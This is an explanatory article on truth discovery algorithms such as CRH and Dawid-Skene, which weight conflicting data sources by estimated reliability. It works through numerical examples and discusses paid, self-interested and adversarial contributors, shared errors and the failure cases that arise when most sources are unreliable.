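# Truth discovery when the data sources are self-interested

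## How truth discovery works and who supplies its data

Truth discovery is a family of algorithms that settle conflicts between data sources. Several websites, sensors or people report on the same fact, their reports disagree, and the right answer isn't available. The algorithm estimates how reliable each source is from the reports alone, and uses those estimates to pick or compute the most credible value. The methods come from database research, where the sources were mostly websites and data feeds. Engineers have since applied them to patients' reviews of drugs, reports of petrol shortages after a disaster, and air-quality readings from people's phones. In some of these uses the sources are paid workers who decide for themselves how much care to take, which matters because the algorithms need plenty of decent reports to start from.

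Papers on truth discovery usually refer to "sources", and papers on crowdsourcing refer to "workers". The word "contributor" covers both and means a person or organisation that supplies data.

### Why a vote or an average falls short

In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) searched Google for the height of Mount Everest and found 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet among the top results. A majority vote picks 29,035 because it appeared most often. The survey takes 29,029, the number on Wikipedia at the time, as the truth. Averaging the three figures gives 29,022, which matches none of them.

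Voting and averaging are flawed because they treat every contributor as equally reliable. The survey illustrates the problem with a small table in which three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Majority vote | Truth discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia | Virginia |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
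| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | Delhi | Porbandar |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya | Hawaii |
| F. Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right about all six politicians, but the vote still gets two of them wrong. On Gandhi the three sources give three different cities, so the vote can only pick one at random. On Obama two sources make the same mistake and outvote the one that is right. On the other four politicians, Source 2 agrees with the majority every time, Source 3 three times and Source 1 once. That record is a reason to give Source 2 more weight on Gandhi and Obama, and truth discovery turns this reasoning into a procedure.

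The table assumes that each question has exactly one right answer. This works for a birthplace or an ISBN, but not for authorship, because a book can have several authors. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) treats questions with several right answers as a separate problem. Most truth discovery methods, including all those below, assume a single right answer.

### The two-step loop

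Truth discovery estimates both the true values and how much to trust each contributor. Each estimate depends on the other, so the method starts with a guess at one, computes the other from it, and alternates between them until the numbers settle.

Suppose contributor $s$ reports the number $x_{sm}$ on task $m$, and has a weight $w_s$. One step holds the weights fixed and estimates each truth as a weighted average:

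$$x_m^* = \frac{\sum_s w_s\, x_{sm}}{\sum_s w_s}$$

If the answers are categories such as cities, a weighted vote takes the place of the average. The other step holds the estimated truths fixed and recomputes the weights:

$$w_s = f\Big(\sum_m d(x_{sm},\, x_m^*)\Big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between a report and the current estimate, and $f$ is any function that falls as the distance grows. Contributors whose data lie close to the estimates gain weight, and contributors with more weight pull the estimates towards their data. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2018) describe the loop in this form for phone readings in *Towards Differentially Private Truth Discovery for Crowd Sensing Systems*, and note that methods differ in $d$ and $f$ but share the same principle. Most methods begin with equal weights, so the first estimate is a plain vote or average. They stop when another round barely changes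 the results.

A widely used choice of $f$ comes from CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data". In 2014 Li, Li and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, proposed the weight

$$w_s = \log \frac{\sum_{s'} D_{s'}}{D_s}, \qquad D_s = \sum_m (x_{sm} - x_m^*)^2$$

That is, add up everyone's squared deviations from the current estimates, divide by the contributor's own, and take the logarithm. A contributor who accounts for half of all the deviation gets a weight of log 2, about 0.69. One who accounts for a hundredth of it gets log 100, about 4.6. (The base of the logarithm is irrelevant, since it rescales all the weights together.)

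The original paper also divides each squared distance by the spread of the reports on that item, so that items with a wide range don't dominate those with a narrow one. In its experiments, it uses the largest deviation as the numerator instead of the total, which brings the worst contributor's weight to about zero. The version above omits both refinements to make it easier to follow by hand.

### Five contributors and three readings

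In one example, five contributors each measure three quantities whose true values are 10, 20 and 30. Four of them, A to D, are off by at most half a unit. The fifth, E, has a badly calibrated instrument that always reads 8 too high. The algorithm has only the readings, and it starts from their plain averages of 11.7, 21.7 and 31.5, which are all too high because of E.

| Contributor | Readings | Squared deviation from the averages | CRH weight |
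|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5, 19.5, 30 | 8.53 | 2.89 |
| B | 9.5, 20.5, 30.5 | 7.28 | 3.05 |
| C | 10, 20.5, 29.5 | 8.33 | 2.92 |
| D | 10.5, 20, 29.5 | 8.33 | 2.92 |
| E | 18, 28, 38 | 121.63 | 0.24 |

The deviations sum to 154.10. E accounts for 121.63 of that, so its weight is log(154.10 / 121.63), or 0.24, while the others end up near 3. The weighted average of the first reading is now 10.27, so one round has cut its error from 1.7 to about 0.27. The other two estimates move to 20.29 and 30.04.

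In the table, B has the highest weight, although B's true errors are the largest of the four careful contributors'. This is because the starting averages were too high and B's readings happen to run a little high as well. The next round measures errors against the improved estimates, so B gets the lowest weight of the four and E's weight falls to about 0.01. The estimate of the first reading moves to 10.14, close to the 10.125 that averaging A, B, C and D alone would give. After two rounds, the algorithm has nearly excluded E, with no prior information that E's instrument was faulty.

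CRH gives a less clear result on the birthplace table. With a distance of 1 for each mismatch and 0 for each match, the outcome depends on how the first vote breaks the tie over Gandhi's birthplace. If the tie goes to Porbandar, Source 1 has four mismatches, Source 2 has one and Source 3 has two, which gives them weights of 0.56, 1.95 and 1.25. Hawaii then beats Kenya as Obama's birthplace by 1.95 to 1.81, matching the survey's truth discovery result. If the tie goes to Mumbai, Source 3 gets the weight of 1.95, Obama's birthplace stays as Kenya, and Washington's changes from Virginia, which was right, to Maryland. If it goes to Delhi, Obama's birthplace also stays as Kenya, and Gandhi's is tied again. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that different ways of breaking ties can produce quite different weights. Six facts are also very few for judging three sources, and with more facts any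 single tie would matter less.

Combining evidence from different kinds of data helps with such thin records. In the CRH paper's example, three databases list the city and height of five people. For one of them, Joe, two databases give New York and one correctly gives Washington, DC. The cities alone hardly separate the database that is right about Joe from the worst one, but the heights do, because the worst database is off by 10 centimetres or more on every person. When the algorithm scores cities and heights together, it gives the database that is right about Joe more weight than the other two combined, and in the second round it changes Joe's city to Washington, DC.

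### Three ways to build the loop

The survey sorts the methods into three groups, according to how researchers arrived at this loop. In the *iterative* methods, the designer writes down two plausible update rules and alternates them. In one such method, Investment, each contributor spreads its reliability evenly over the claims it makes, as if buying shares in them. A claim's score is the total invested in it, raised to the power 1.2. Contributors then divide that score in proportion to their stakes. Because of the exponent, a claim with many strong backers returns more than they put in, and their reliability scores rise in the next round.

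CRH belongs to the *optimisation* methods, which derive the two steps from a single goal. It chooses truths and weights to minimise the weighted total deviation, $\sum_s w_s D_s$. Without a constraint, sending the weights to minus infinity would make this total as small as one likes, so CRH requires the quantities $e^{-w_s}$ to add up to 1. Write $t_s$ for $e^{-w_s}$. With the truths fixed, minimising $-\sum_s D_s \log t_s$ by Lagrange multipliers, subject to the $t_s$ summing to 1, gives $t_s$ proportional to $D_s$. So $t_s$ is contributor $s$'s share of the contributors' combined deviation, and the weight is minus the logarithm of that share, which is the formula above. With the weights fixed, the truth that minimises the weighted squared distance is the weighted average. Neither step can raise the total, and the paper proves that with squared distances the procedure converges to a stationary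 point, where neither step can lower the total further. That point need not be the best solution overall.

*Probabilistic* methods model how the data were generated. In a simple version, each report is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the truth, and a contributor's weight is the precision of their curve (one over its variance). The algorithm looks for the truths and precisions that make the observed reports most likely. It usually does this with expectation maximisation (EM), which, like the methods described earlier, alternates between estimating the hidden truths and re-estimating the parameters.

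How much weighting improves on a plain vote depends on the data. The CRH paper tested its method against known answers, using nine weather forecast sources, 55 stock data sources and 38 flight data sources. Voting got the weather condition wrong 48.4 per cent of the time and CRH 37.6 per cent. CRH cut the error rate from 8.2 to 7.0 per cent for stock data, and only from 8.6 to 8.2 per cent for airport gates. The gains were larger for numerical stock and flight data, where CRH cut the scaled error of a plain median from 3.93 to 2.64 on stock figures and from 7.85 to 4.86 on flight times. On temperatures, the error fell only from 4.99 to 4.69. In simulations with eight sources of very unequal quality, CRH recovered every categorical value, while voting missed 10 per cent of them in one data set and 23 per cent in the other. When the simulated sources were all equally good or equally bad, CRH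 did about as well as voting, as expected, since weights can only help where sources differ.

In *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) implemented twelve truth discovery methods and ran them on synthetic and real data, giving every source the same starting trust. No method consistently outperformed the others.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known probabilistic model is older than the term "truth discovery" and comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make mistakes in filling in a patient's record when the true answer is not available. In the full model, each observer has a table of error rates for every pair of true and recorded answers, such as how often the observer writes "moderate" when the truth is "severe".

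A simplified version, which researchers call the one-coin model, gives each contributor a single number. On any yes/no question contributor $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and wrong with probability $1 - p_i$, independently of the others. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, set out the EM steps. Given the current beliefs about the answers, a contributor's estimated accuracy is the average probability that their answers are right:

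$$p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \Pr(\text{answer of } i \text{ on task } m \text{ is correct})$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks. Given the accuracies, Bayes's rule turns the answers on each task into a new probability of "yes". One multiplies together $p_i$ for every contributor who answered "yes" and $1 - p_i$ for every one who answered "no", does the reverse for "no", and compares the two products.

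If one contributor with accuracy 0.9 answers "yes" and two with accuracy 0.6 answer "no", the product for "yes" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and the product for "no" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. "Yes" is therefore four times as likely, with a probability of 80 per cent, despite losing the vote two to one. Taking logarithms shows that the model, like CRH, amounts to a weighted vote. Here each contributor's weight is $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. A contributor who guesses by flipping a coin has accuracy 0.5 and gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, and Gao and Zhou point out that such a contributor's answers are still useful once the pattern is spotted and the answers are inverted.

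Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, proves that the first pass gives exactly the majority vote in a version of this model that starts every contributor at the same accuracy. The estimated accuracies affect the answers only from the second pass on. So in this model, as in CRH, the first estimates of who is reliable come from the crowd as a whole.

The Dawid-Skene model does well on simulated data. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) had three, five or seven simulated annotators label each item, some of them adversarial, and found that Dawid-Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Without the adversarial annotators, the advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The test favors the model, because the simulated annotators each had a fixed accuracy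 and voted independently, as the model assumes, and real ones may do neither. In particular, an annotator's accuracy can vary because some questions are harder than others. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the theory of school tests and lets the chance of a right answer depend on the gap between the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty. Across six data sets, these models were steadier than most alternatives, though another method did better on some of them.

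All of these models treat reliability as a trait that each contributor has in some amount and that the algorithm measures. That is reasonable for a website or a thermometer.

### When the contributors are paid

Much of the data that truth discovery now handles comes from crowdsourcing, which splits a job into many small tasks and offers them to a large pool of strangers online. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, perhaps the best-known marketplace, a requester posts tasks with guidelines and payment terms, and workers pick the ones they like. Gao and Zhou wrote in 2016 that a label could cost as little as one cent and that hundreds of thousands of labels could arrive in a few hours. The labels are noisy because many workers lack the skill and some are spammers, so requesters have several workers label each item and then combine the answers. Wullschleger and colleagues call that last step label inference,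 and Dawid-Skene is a standard tool for it.

Mobile crowd sensing uses the same arrangement to collect physical measurements. A platform, usually a cloud server, asks people with smartphones to measure something where they are, such as air quality or noise. In *Theseus* (Jin, Su and Nahrstedt, 2017), the platform first announces the tasks and the payment rule, which is the formula that will turn submitted data into payments. Each worker then decides whether to take part and, if so, how much effort to put in. Effort can mean time, attention, phone battery, or simply holding the phone in the hand as instructed instead of leaving it in a pocket. The workers submit their readings, the platform pays them, and a truth discovery algorithm combines the readings into one estimate per task. The platform never learns the true values and cannot observe the workers' effort.

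The survey by Li and colleagues distinguishes the two settings by who controls the data. Truth discovery in its original form is passive, because the analyst takes whatever sources exist, while crowdsourcing is active, because the requester decides what data to order and how much. Workers also respond to the requester's payment terms, which they read before starting, whereas a website that lists the wrong birthplace for Gandhi would do so whether or not an algorithm ever read the page. In the model by Jin and colleagues, workers therefore partly choose how reliable they are. Their errors follow a bell curve around the truth, as in the probabilistic methods above, but the width of the curve depends on effort, within limits set by skill and equipment.

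Besides people, the new contributors include agents built on large language models, which often give conflicting answers to the same question. Berti-Equille applies truth discovery to these agents. Her concern, which does not involve money, is that many of them run on the same underlying model and so make the same mistakes.

### Utility, equilibrium and dominant strategies

When contributors can choose how to act, predicting the quality of their data requires predicting their choices, and the papers on paid contributors use game theory to do this. The basic quantity is *utility*, which in this literature means a contributor's payment minus the cost of their effort. A worker who earns 5 for a task with an effort cost of 2 has a utility of 3. Someone who doesn't take part has a utility of zero, so people won't take part if they expect a payment rule to leave them with less than zero. A contributor's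 plan of action is a *strategy*. The setting is a *game* because one person's payment may depend on what others do. Jin and colleagues study a non-cooperative game, in which the players act separately and make no deals.

Two people, Ann and Ben, each measure the noise on the same street. Careful measurement costs 2 and careless measurement costs nothing. Careful readings always match each other, and a careless reading never matches another reading. The platform pays each person 5 if the readings match and 1 if they do not. The table gives Ann's utility first and Ben's second.

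| | Ben careful | Ben careless |
|---|---|---|
| Ann careful | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| Ann careless | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Both being careful is an equilibrium, because if Ann alone slacks off, her payoff drops from 3 to 1. Both being careless is also an equilibrium, because if Ann alone takes care, the effort lowers her payoff by 2, her reading still matches nothing, and she ends up at −1. Both people would prefer the careful equilibrium, but the payment rule doesn't determine which one they reach.

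Suppose instead that the platform has its own calibrated microphone on the street, and pays 5 for a reading close to that microphone's and 1 for any other. Ann then gets 3 from being careful and 1 from being careless, whatever Ben does. Careful work is now a *dominant strategy*, the best choice regardless of what others do. This is a much stronger property than equilibrium because Ann doesn't have to predict what Ben will do. But the rule only works where the platform has its own microphone, and there it might not need Ann's reading.

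Under the matching rule, a careful contributor's payment depends on whether the other contributor is also careful, but real contributors rarely know each other. Ann may not know whether Ben finds careful work easy or difficult. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each contributor is uncertain about the others' characteristics and does as well as possible on average, given what they believe and how the others behave. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will be careful with probability $q$. If she is careful, her expected payment is $5q + (1 - q)$, and subtracting 2 for her effort leaves $4q - 1$. If she is careless, she gets 1 for certain. Taking care is therefore worthwhile for her only if $q$ is above one half.

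## Why the method needs enough reliable sources

In the example with five contributors, the algorithm could exclude E because the other four were nearly right, which kept the first plain average close enough to the truth for E to stand out. With fewer accurate contributors, the same calculation excludes the wrong people.

### Equal starting weights

The survey by Li and colleagues notes that most truth discovery methods start every contributor at the same weight, so their results may depend on the majority. Waguih and Berti-Équille found that raising or lowering the starting trust of all sources together generally did not change the precision of the twelve methods (the share of the values they accepted that were true). The Dawid-Skene model has a similar dependence on the majority. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe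 majority voting as a way to start the EM algorithm, which then converges to a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve, although a very different one may be better. The starting point can therefore determine the result.

On some tasks the majority answer is a poor starting point. The survey cites a project that combined the output of 18 systems for extracting facts from text, in which 62 per cent of the true answers each came from only one or two systems.

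Suppose A and B keep their readings from the earlier example, but C and D now have nearly the same fault as E. The true values are still 10, 20 and 30. C reads 8, 8.5 and 7.5 too high, D reads 8.5, 8 and 7.5 too high, and E reads 8 too high every time. The plain averages are 14.9, 24.9 and 34.7.

| Contributor | Readings | Squared deviation from the averages | CRH weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5, 19.5, 30 | 70.61 | 1.17 |
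| B | 9.5, 20.5, 30.5 | 66.16 | 1.24 |
| C | 18, 28.5, 37.5 | 30.41 | 2.01 |
| D | 18.5, 28, 37.5 | 30.41 | 2.01 |
| E | 18, 28, 38 | 30.11 | 2.02 |

The two accurate contributors, A and B, now have the lowest weights. The error of the first estimate grows from 4.9 to 5.8 after one round and 6.7 after two, and it settles at about 7.5. A plain average would have been more accurate. The error stays below 8 only because A and B each account for about half of the total deviation, which leaves them a weight of about log 2, or 0.69. If the weight formula uses the largest single deviation instead of the total, as in the CRH paper's experiments, A and B lose almost all their weight and the error passes 8 after two rounds.

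In this run, as in the earlier one, a group of contributors agree closely, a few others report values far from theirs, and the weights settle. We can tell that the first run went well and the second badly only by comparing the results with the true values, which the algorithm doesn't have.

### Why the labels can come out reversed

For yes/no tasks, the answers alone can't distinguish one set of truths and contributor accuracies from its opposite. In the one-coin Dawid-Skene model, suppose every true answer is reversed and every accuracy $p_i$ is replaced with $1 - p_i$. If a task's true answer was yes, it is now no, and contributor $i$ wrongly answers "yes" with probability $1 - (1 - p_i) = p_i$, the same as before. Any set of answers therefore has the same probability under both descriptions, so collecting more answers can't separate them. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A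 Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, point out this swap and list several papers that rule it out by assuming that the contributors' average accuracy exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

Suppose eleven contributors answer yes-or-no questions, seven of them correctly 80 per cent of the time and four correctly 20 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy is 0.58. Given a long enough record of answers, someone who assumes that the average is above one half can tell which contributors are reliable. If instead four contributors are right 80 per cent of the time and seven are right 20 per cent of the time, the average is 0.42. Their answers look just like the first group's would if every correct answer were reversed, so the same assumption leads to the wrong answer on nearly every question.

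Li, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models*, simulated eleven workers labelling 300 items. Each worker had an 80 per cent chance of labelling any item, and the workers' average accuracy varied from 0 to 1. When average accuracy was above one half, EM made almost exactly as many errors as an ideal rule that was given each worker's true accuracy. When it was below one half, EM's error rate was close to 1, while the ideal rule's stayed close to 0 because it could reverse the answers of workers who were usually wrong.

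Gao and Zhou use this assumption in the final step of their algorithm. Their version of EM arrives at either the true labels or the true labels reversed. They then average the contributors' estimated accuracies and reverse all the labels if the result is one half or less. Their guarantee for this step holds if the true average accuracy exceeds one half by at least $2\sqrt{\log M/(nM)}$, where $n$ is the number of contributors and $M$ the number of tasks. With 100 contributors and 120,000 tasks, that margin is only about 0.002. Because the condition applies to the average, a few very good contributors can satisfy it even if everyone else is guessing.

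*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that the full Dawid-Skene error tables can be worked out from how often pairs of annotators give each combination of answers, but only up to a reshuffling of the answers. Three possible answers can be arranged in six ways, compared with two ways for two answers. The result also requires that, for each answer, some annotator seldom gives that answer wrongly. One annotator who is good at every answer is enough, and nobody has to know who it is, provided that this person has labelled some of the same items as each of the others. The paper suggests assigning the work so that every pair of annotators labels some of the same items.

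Shah and Wainwright's group instead assumes that every worker has at least an even chance of being right on every question. They cite evidence that workers on crowdsourcing platforms at worst answer at random and do not try to be wrong. That is plausible for people labelling pictures of cats and dogs, who gain nothing from a wrong answer. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe settings where it isn't plausible, such as firms writing good reviews of their own products and bad reviews of their rivals', or students who grade each other's work and can agree to inflate the marks.

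### How far above one half the average must be

An average accuracy just over one half settles which way round the labels go, but a plain vote also needs enough contributors. Suppose $n$ contributors answer every task, independently of each other, with average accuracy $a$ above one half. The 2013 paper by Li and colleagues shows that the expected share of tasks on which the majority is wrong is at most

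$$e^{-2n(a - 1/2)^2}$$

On a typical task, a share $a$ of the answers is right. The vote fails only if chance lowers that share to one half or less, and the formula gives an upper bound on the probability of this among $n$ independent answers.

| Average accuracy | Bound on the error rate with 100 contributors | Contributors needed for a bound of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000002 | 26 |
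| 0.70 | 0.0003 | 58 |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 231 |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | 922 |

Halving the gap between the contributors' average accuracy and 0.5 quadruples the number of contributors needed. If the average accuracy of a platform's workers falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the platform needs four times as many workers for the same guarantee.

The upper bound is loose when the gap is small. If all 100 contributors have accuracy 0.55, the majority is wrong on about 16 per cent of tasks, while the bound in the table is 61 per cent. The bound also gets weaker if each contributor answers only some of the tasks, because the exponent is then multiplied by the square of the chance that a contributor answers a given task. In one real data set from the paper, 164 workers supplied 8,000 labels for 800 pairs of sentences, so each worker labelled about 6 per cent of the pairs on average. Even at an average accuracy of 0.8,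 the bound is then 0.90, which is too high to be useful, although each pair has about ten labels.

When average accuracy is below one half, the expected error rate is at least one minus the same expression. With 100 contributors at an average accuracy of 0.3, the vote is expected to be wrong on at least 99.97 per cent of tasks. Adding contributors with the same average accuracy brings the error rate closer to 100 per cent.

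The paper's guarantee for weighted voting requires even higher average accuracy, at least about 0.57 with 100 workers and 0.71 with 15. It covers a single round, in which a plain vote estimates the true labels, each worker is weighted by how often they agree with those estimates, and a weighted vote gives the final labels. In a simulation with 15 workers and 3,000 items, the plain vote beat the weighted one at the minimum accuracy for that number of workers, because the weights came from an unreliable vote. At higher accuracy, the weighted vote did better.

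When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most people are wrong, as long as their errors are spread across different answers. In the simplest model that Li and Yu describe, a contributor who errs is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. With five possible answers and an accuracy of 0.4, each wrong answer gets 15 per cent of the votes on average, so the right one still tends to win. Under that model, any accuracy above one fifth is enough if the crowd is large enough. But if the 60 per cent who err all choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins.

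### Independent noise and shared error

All these guarantees assume that the contributors, or at least the good ones, make their mistakes independently. Independent errors in numerical readings partly cancel out when the readings are averaged. If each of $n$ unbiased readings has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For example, a hundred readings with a typical error of 2 degrees give an average with a typical error of 0.2 degrees.

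A shared error doesn't cancel. Suppose each reading's error is the sum of a part that all contributors have in common, with standard deviation $\tau$, and an individual part with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error of the average then has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

and additional contributors reduce only the second term. If half of the variance behind the typical error of 2 degrees is shared, a hundred readings give an average with a typical error of 1.42 degrees, and a million would still leave it at 1.41. This could happen if everyone measures street noise with the phone in a pocket, because all the readings are then too low.

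Copying also produces shared errors, since a mistake on one website spreads to every site that copies its data. AI agents that run on the same underlying model may share errors too, as Berti-Equille warned. Weights make shared errors worse because truth discovery gives more weight to contributors close to the consensus, and contributors with the same error are close to each other. This is why C, D and E gained weight in the second run of the five-contributor example.

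The Dawid-Skene model can correct reversed answers on yes/no tasks by inverting them. But if most contributors reverse their answers, it inverts the correct answers instead.

### When most contributors are unreliable

Jin, Su and Nahrstedt argue in *Theseus* that truth discovery can hardly, if at all, give accurate results when the vast majority of workers are unreliable. Whether this is true depends on what the unreliable workers do.

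The claim is too strong if the unreliable workers merely guess. Gao and Zhou analyse a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else flips a coin. A plain vote fails once there are fewer experts than about the square root of the crowd size. With 10,000 contributors including 100 experts, the majority is wrong on about 16 per cent of tasks. With 40 experts it is wrong on about 34 per cent, and for larger crowds with proportionally fewer experts the error rate approaches 50 per cent. In the same setting, the error of the Dawid-Skene estimate shrinks exponentially as the number of experts grows, even when at least 99 per cent of the crowd is guessing.

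Consider one round of the algorithm in the case with 100 experts. The first vote is right on 84 per cent of tasks, so an expert agrees with it 84 per cent of the time and gets a weight of log(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. A coin-flipper agrees with it about half the time and gets a weight close to zero. The first vote therefore only has to be better than chance, as long as there are enough tasks to tell 84 per cent from 50. Among other conditions, Gao and Zhou's proof requires at least $n^2 \log M$ tasks, which for 100 contributors means more than 110,000 tasks, each answered by everyone. Fewer may be enough in practice.

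The claim is also too strong for the model in *Theseus*, where a worker's readings form a bell curve centred on the truth and low effort only makes the curve wider. The average of 100 careless readings, each with a typical error of 10, has a typical error of 1. The platform can therefore still get accurate results, but it has to pay for many more readings.

The claim holds if the unreliable majority make the same mistake or reverse their answers. In the second run of the five-contributor example, only three contributors were wrong, and the algorithm still settled on their error.

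Waguih and Berti-Équille compared methods on such cases, using generated data sets with 50 sources and 1,000 questions. In the scenario they call fully pessimistic, 80 per cent of the sources were always wrong and the rest always right. When the sources gave few different answers to each question, most methods chose the true value only 10 to 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking at random. "Few" meant fewer than eight answers per question if a handful of sources covered most of the questions, and fewer than four if every source covered a quarter of them. Precision rose with the number of different answers, because the false claims were then divided among more answers.

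In a milder scenario, 80 per cent of the sources were right a fifth of the time and the rest were right four fifths of the time. The best method, SimpleLCA, which fits a probabilistic model by EM, had a precision above 0.55 once there were at least four different answers per question. The other methods needed at least seven to reach 0.50. In another scenario, the sources ranged from one that always lied to one that always told the truth, and every method's precision stayed close to zero. The authors found this discouraging, since the quality of real online sources may well vary in that way. When most sources were reliable, nearly all the methods had close to perfect precision.

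Across five real data sets, the best method for each one beat a plain vote by an average of only about three percentage points of precision. On hourly weather data, where the sources were often wrong, the plain vote reached a precision of 0.63 and the best method reached 0.64.

### Repairs that use only the data

The coin-flipping example suggests looking for the correct minority when most of the crowd is wrong. This works because Gao and Zhou's experts are good at everything. Most methods likewise assume that a source is equally likely to be right about any item, which the survey calls the source consistency assumption.

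An example that Gao and Zhou credit to Nihar Shah breaks the assumption. Half of the contributors are right 80 per cent of the time on common tasks and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 tasks are common. The specialists in rare tasks are then right about 50 per cent of the time overall, so the Dawid-Skene method gives them almost no weight and relies on people who are guessing to decide the rare tasks. A plain vote avoids this problem because the contributors' average accuracy is 65 per cent on both kinds of task. Adding contributors brings the plain vote's error towards zero, but it doesn't help the Dawid-Skene method with the rare tasks.

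Another approach relies on the negative weights that the Dawid-Skene model gives to contributors who are usually wrong. In the crowd of eleven, with seven contributors right 80 per cent of the time and four right 20 per cent of the time, a plain vote fails on 24 per cent of tasks. Inverting the answers of the four cuts that to 1.2 per cent. But the choice of which group to invert depends on the first vote or the assumption about average accuracy. If four contributors were good and seven were usually wrong, the method would invert the answers of the good ones. Inversion also works best with two possible answers. If a source is always wrong about birthplaces, we can rule out the city it names as Gandhi's birthplace, but we still don't know where he was born.

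Cosine, one of the twelve methods in the 2014 comparison, can assign negative trust scores. In the fully pessimistic scenario, it reached a precision of 0.95 when each question had three different answers and each source covered a quarter of the questions, while most of the other methods did worse than chance. It did this well only in a narrow range of settings, and across the pessimistic scenarios in general it ranked below a plain vote.

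Copy detection deals with shared errors. If two sources make many of the same mistakes, one has probably copied from the other, or both from a third, whereas two sources that agree on true values may both be well informed. DEPEN, a method Dong and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses this idea to estimate the probability that one source depends on another, and reduces the copier's vote accordingly. If copiers copy 80 per cent of their values, and the estimated probability that one source copies from another is 90 per cent, the copier's vote counts as 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28 of a full vote.

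Waguih and Berti-Équille tested an extension of DEPEN, which also lets sources differ in accuracy, with and without its copy detection. On flight data, precision was 0.91 with copy detection and 0.79 without it, compared with 0.82 for a plain vote. On weather data, copy detection lowered precision from 0.64 to 0.52. Different weather sources tend to report similar numbers even without copying, and Waguih and Berti-Équille think this caused the drop. Comparing every pair of sources is also slow. With 10,000 sources and 1,000 questions, the methods that compared every pair took about an hour and a half, while the fastest of the other methods took at most 16 seconds.

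Copy detection has two further weaknesses. Li and colleagues note in their survey that it doesn't work if sources copy from a good source, because they share few mistakes. It also identifies mistakes by comparing claims with the current estimate of the truth, which may be wrong. In the second run of the five-contributor example, the estimates end up about 7 units too high. The two honest contributors, A and B, therefore both appear to be about 7 units too low on everything, and a detector would find shared errors in their data.

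Some methods adjust for any correlation between sources, not just copying, such as that between two programs that use the same rules to extract facts. Others sort sources into groups and combine the answers at group level, so that ten related sources count about as much as one. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) does something similar for contributors who intend harm and may work together. The method starts from a grid showing how often each pair of contributors agrees. If honest contributors follow the Dawid-Skene model, their columns are all mixtures of the same few basic columns (four for yes/no tasks). Adversaries' columns need not fit this pattern, so the method can split the crowd into two groups. It then merges the suspected adversaries' answers into a single vote, which limits their influence without discarding their answers entirely.

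In principle, this needs only five honest contributors out of 100 on yes/no tasks, as long as the adversaries don't see the honest answers. The difficulty is knowing which group is honest. The paper offers two ways to decide, both of which rely on something outside the data. The platform either knows one contributor it can trust or assumes that the honest group is larger.

### Repairs that bring in outside information

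A few known answers can also show which group to believe. In the second run of the five-contributor example, suppose the platform knows that the first quantity is 10 and computes the CRH weights from the errors on that reading alone. A and B each get a weight of 6.69, and the other three get about 1.1 each. The estimate of the second quantity is then 21.6, which is closer to the true value of 20 than the plain average of 24.9. Several methods in the survey by Li and colleagues use labelled truths in this way, and even a small set improved the results. Other methods take their starting weights from a trusted external source.

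For yes/no tasks, known answers can show whether the labels are the right way round. Suppose 100 contributors with an average accuracy of 0.55 each answer ten questions to which the platform already knows the answers. By the same kind of bound as above, the probability that half or fewer of the 1,000 answers are right is at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 per cent. Measuring each contributor separately takes many more known answers, and basing pay on them takes more still. Some tasks have no single right answer to check against. Steinhardt and colleagues give the examples of translating a paragraph and drawing an interesting picture.

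Their own method uses a small number of judgments that the platform's manager makes after the fact. In their basic setting, $n$ raters score $n$ items between 0 and 1, and the manager wants to find the best items, say the top tenth. A fraction $\alpha$ of the raters, possibly a minority, is reliable, which means that their scores match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including collude, and they may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

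Steinhardt and colleagues explain why the manager has to rate some items when $\alpha$ is below one half. An adversary could deliberately cause the label-swapping problem by creating a group of fake raters that behaves exactly like the reliable group, except that the items are shuffled. The two groups would be equally large and consistent, so the manager could not tell from their ratings alone which was reliable.

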